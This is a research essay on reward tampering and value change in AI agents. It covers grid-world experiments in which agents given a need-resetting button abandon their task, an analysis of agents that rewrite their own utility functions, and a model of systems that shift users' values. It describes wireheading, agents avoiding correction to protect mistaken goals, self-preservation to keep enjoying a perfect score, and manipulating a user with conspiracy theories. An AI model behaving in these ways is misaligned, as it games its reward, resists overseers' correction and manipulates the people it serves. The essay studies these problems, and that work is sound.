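Computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, instead of its latest sensor reading, may prevent it from gaining by tampering with the input. An animal that remembers faking its gauge knows that it has no more energy than before, so it gains nothing. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth and the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The need must also correspond to a fact beyond the stored number, such as how much energy the animal has. If a need is only a counter in a program, setting the counter to zero really does remove the need, and the agent does worse at the task that the designer wanted the need to encourage.

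### The case for goals that an agent can satisfy

Some researchers hope that needs like hunger could make artificial agents safer. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) argue for giving agents bounded goals, with penalties for having too much as well as too little. An agent that already has enough food gains nothing by getting more, so it has less reason to do anything extreme. It also has to balance its needs, because plenty of food does not make up for a lack of water.

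Pihlakas and Pyykkö built small grid worlds to test agents. In one, the agent has to keep its food and water within a healthy range while collecting gold coins, which have no upper limit. If the agent added up its scores, enough gold could outweigh any amount of thirst. They therefore propose penalties that grow exponentially as a need moves further out of range.

Under this proposal, an agent at its set point might still take drastic action to guard against a small risk of leaving it. But a limit on reward should at least make cheating less attractive, since cheating can't earn more than the limit.

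### A button that resets the agent's needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a limit is enough, using agents that played two small grid games. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to get a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a task reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and less if it is slow.

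The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount per step and stays between 0 and 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door lowers the matching need to zero or nearly zero. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. On each step, the agent's reward is the fall in drive plus any task reward.

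In some runs, an action that otherwise does nothing resets all three needs to zero. Pressing this button on the first step earns the whole 0.75 at once, and no amount of further pressing can bring the total above 0.75. As with any reward for reducing drive, the undiscounted total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, which is never negative. A press only makes the next drive zero, so the cap still holds. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves it for 16 steps after a press, each need reaches 0.1 and drive reaches 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 along the way and gets 0.03 back when it presses again. Discounting makes this exchange slightly worse for the agent, because the loss comes first. (The cap covers only reward for reducing drive, so the bonus for palatable food in the model of overeating has no such limit.)

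Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run, each with its own random seed. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes towards the end. The table shows the results for DoorKey. Normalisation is an optional part of PPO that rescales each batch of learning signals to a standard size.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with button | Solved without button |
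|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it.

The agents kept choosing almost at random among the seven available actions, rather than pressing the button obsessively as the rats did. With the slower growth rate and normalisation on, they typically pressed it on 6% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. They picked up the key in most DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

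With normalisation on, agents without needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step solved it in all 20 runs if they couldn't reset those needs, but in only 1 if they could reset them by pressing a button. A penalty of 0.01 per press raised this to 3 runs, and penalties of 0.1 and 1 each raised it to 20. With the 0.1 penalty, agents learned more slowly than those without a button. Metoyer tested these penalties only in DoorKey, at the slower growth rate and with normalisation on.

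### Why didn't the agents learn?

The agents gave up the task even though they could have earned more reward by completing it. An agent that fails the task earns no task reward, so its total is at most 0.75 however often it presses the button. A typical shortest solution to DoorKey takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of 0.98. If the agent presses the button once at the start and then follows that path, its needs grow for 17 steps, which lowers its total by at most about 0.034 at the slower rate. It earns about 1.7 in total before discounting.

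Metoyer sampled 200 random layouts of each game and found that, on every one, some path that solved the task earned more than any agent could earn by failing. In the settings with a button, the best solution tried on each layout earned at least 1.46 after discounting, while the trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. The margin was smallest in DoorKey without a button when needs grew by 1/20 per step. Needs then rose so quickly that the shortest path earned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts, but allowing the agent to drop the key and pick it up once more raised the lowest return to 0.97.

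The best policy includes some tampering. In a simplified version of DoorKey, an ideal agent pressed the button once or twice and still went to the goal. Pressing gained it only 0.012 to 0.048, and at the slower growth rate a penalty just above 0.011 per press was enough to stop it. This may be why a penalty of 0.01 had little effect on the trained agents and 0.1 worked, although Metoyer tested no values in between.

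The likely problem is that the button made the reward for relieving needs too easy to collect. An agent acting at random presses it about once every seven steps, which should keep its needs low without any learning. In Metoyer's replays, the trained agents acted almost at random and still collected 93–96% of the cap. The button also removes the guidance that needs normally give. Picking up the key earns about 0.25 when the matching need is 0.5, but seven steps after a press the need is only about 0.04 and relieving it earns 0.002. This explains why the needs stopped helping. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that they did harm because the frequent rewards from pressing obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal.

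Farming, in which agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key, was another failure to find the most rewarding strategy. It occurred in DoorKey without a button and with normalisation on. None of 20 agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 did at 1/30. The other two needs kept rising while agents farmed, and at a growth rate of 1/20, the farmers' average reward for need relief was below −1.2 per episode.

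The cap may still have helped. With normalisation off, no agent with a capped reward farmed, but all 20 agents did when Metoyer gave them a fixed bonus for every event instead. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and received a bonus of 77.

Metoyer did the layout calculations after the experiments. They assume an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 area. The experiments also cover only two small games and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. One setting rewards the agent for varied behaviour, so changing it might matter a great deal for agents that act almost at random.

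Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and the paper reports all of them. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, including a formula for predicting farming and the expectation that farming would also persist in KeyCorridor. Metoyer also wrongly expected a penalty of 0.1 to leave most agents failing. As predicted, the button displaced the task in both games, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance.

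These results only partly support Pihlakas and Pyykkö's proposal. The cap removed the reason to abandon the task, and the agents that failed were useless but not dangerous. But capping the gains from cheating doesn't ensure that an agent learns to do anything else, especially if cheating is easy and earns almost the maximum.

### Judging a change by old values or new ones

Metoyer's button changes the agent's needs and leaves the reward function alone. An agent that can also change its reward function has to judge the change by some standard, and the old and new functions may disagree. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse this with a model in which each action also selects the utility function that the agent will have on the next step. (A utility function plays the role of a reward function here.)

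One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. Suppose the program now wins 60% of its games, each win is worth 1, and after the change it would stop trying and lose every game. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value an average game.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future self to | No change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
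| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Play as now, or stop trying | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Play as now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Stop trying after the change | 0.6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. In the worst case, it then cares only about staying in operation to go on enjoying its perfect score. Yang's agents, which choose their own needs weights and score themselves by those weights, are hedonistic in this sense. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only changes itself in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his result covers only agents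 that change themselves only when they expect a strict gain. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

A realistic agent protects its goals even when they are wrong. In the grid where the program mistakenly rewards rocks, it judges the future by its present reward function and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues (2019) also consider an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or to flip the signs itself, so the user can correct it, and it then collects diamonds as intended. This agent resembles the ignorant agent in the chess example, where indifference to changes was a weakness. Which design is better depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidental changes or about being unable to make deliberate ones.

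The designer could also have the agent treat the user's true wishes as a fixed unknown and any correction as evidence about them. Such an agent would visit the user as soon as possible. However, if the designer incorrectly specifies how the user's behaviour reflects those wishes, the agent may ignore a valid correction. Even a well-designed agent might pressure the user for information.

Refusing to change the reward function, or planning as if it were fixed, would not stop an agent from pressing Metoyer's button, because the original function already rewards a fall in needs, whatever causes it.

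### When the values belong to a person

The same question comes up when an AI system serves someone whose values it can influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a dynamic-reward MDP in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The person's cognitive state, θ, determines which of a set of reward functions the person holds at a given time. The system's actions can change both the outside world and θ.

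A modeller could add θ to the state, as with hunger, and reward each step by the values the person holds at that moment. Carroll and colleagues object that this already assumes which values should count. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values doing nothing at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Once he has seen them, he values seeing more at 100. Over three steps, showing them every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the values he holds at each moment, while doing nothing earns 30. By his original values, showing them every time earns −300.

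Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Values that judge each step | Shows Bob conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person holds at that moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person holds at the end | Yes | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Those the person held at the start | No | Can lock in old values |
| Those the person would have held without the system | No | Rules out helping people improve their values beyond that |
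| Current values, with no influence on how they develop | No | Often allows only inaction |
| Current values, looking one step ahead | No | Ignores later harm |
| One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice |
| All values the person could come to hold, each of which must accept the result over inaction | No | Often allows only inaction |

A system that judges outcomes by a person's original values can still end up changing those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now values each step as a poet at −10. A system that looks only one step ahead fails with clickbait, which a user enjoys now but which erodes their trust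 in later recommendations.

They conclude that all eight objectives risk either unwanted influence or too much caution. A designer also can't find the right objective from the numbers alone. In another example, a fitness app can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first but is glad of it once she has more energy. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so a general rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also stops the app from nudging Diana, even if nudging her seems right.

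Hunger doesn't usually create this conflict. Carroll and colleagues doubt that someone who refuses a second breakfast has changed values in any important sense. A hungry animal and a full one can agree that food is worth more to the hungry one, so a single reward function covers both. But showing Bob conspiracy theories is bad by his original values, even after he has come to believe them, and good by his later values. Both judgments are about Bob in the same condition, so adding that condition to the state does not determine which values to use.
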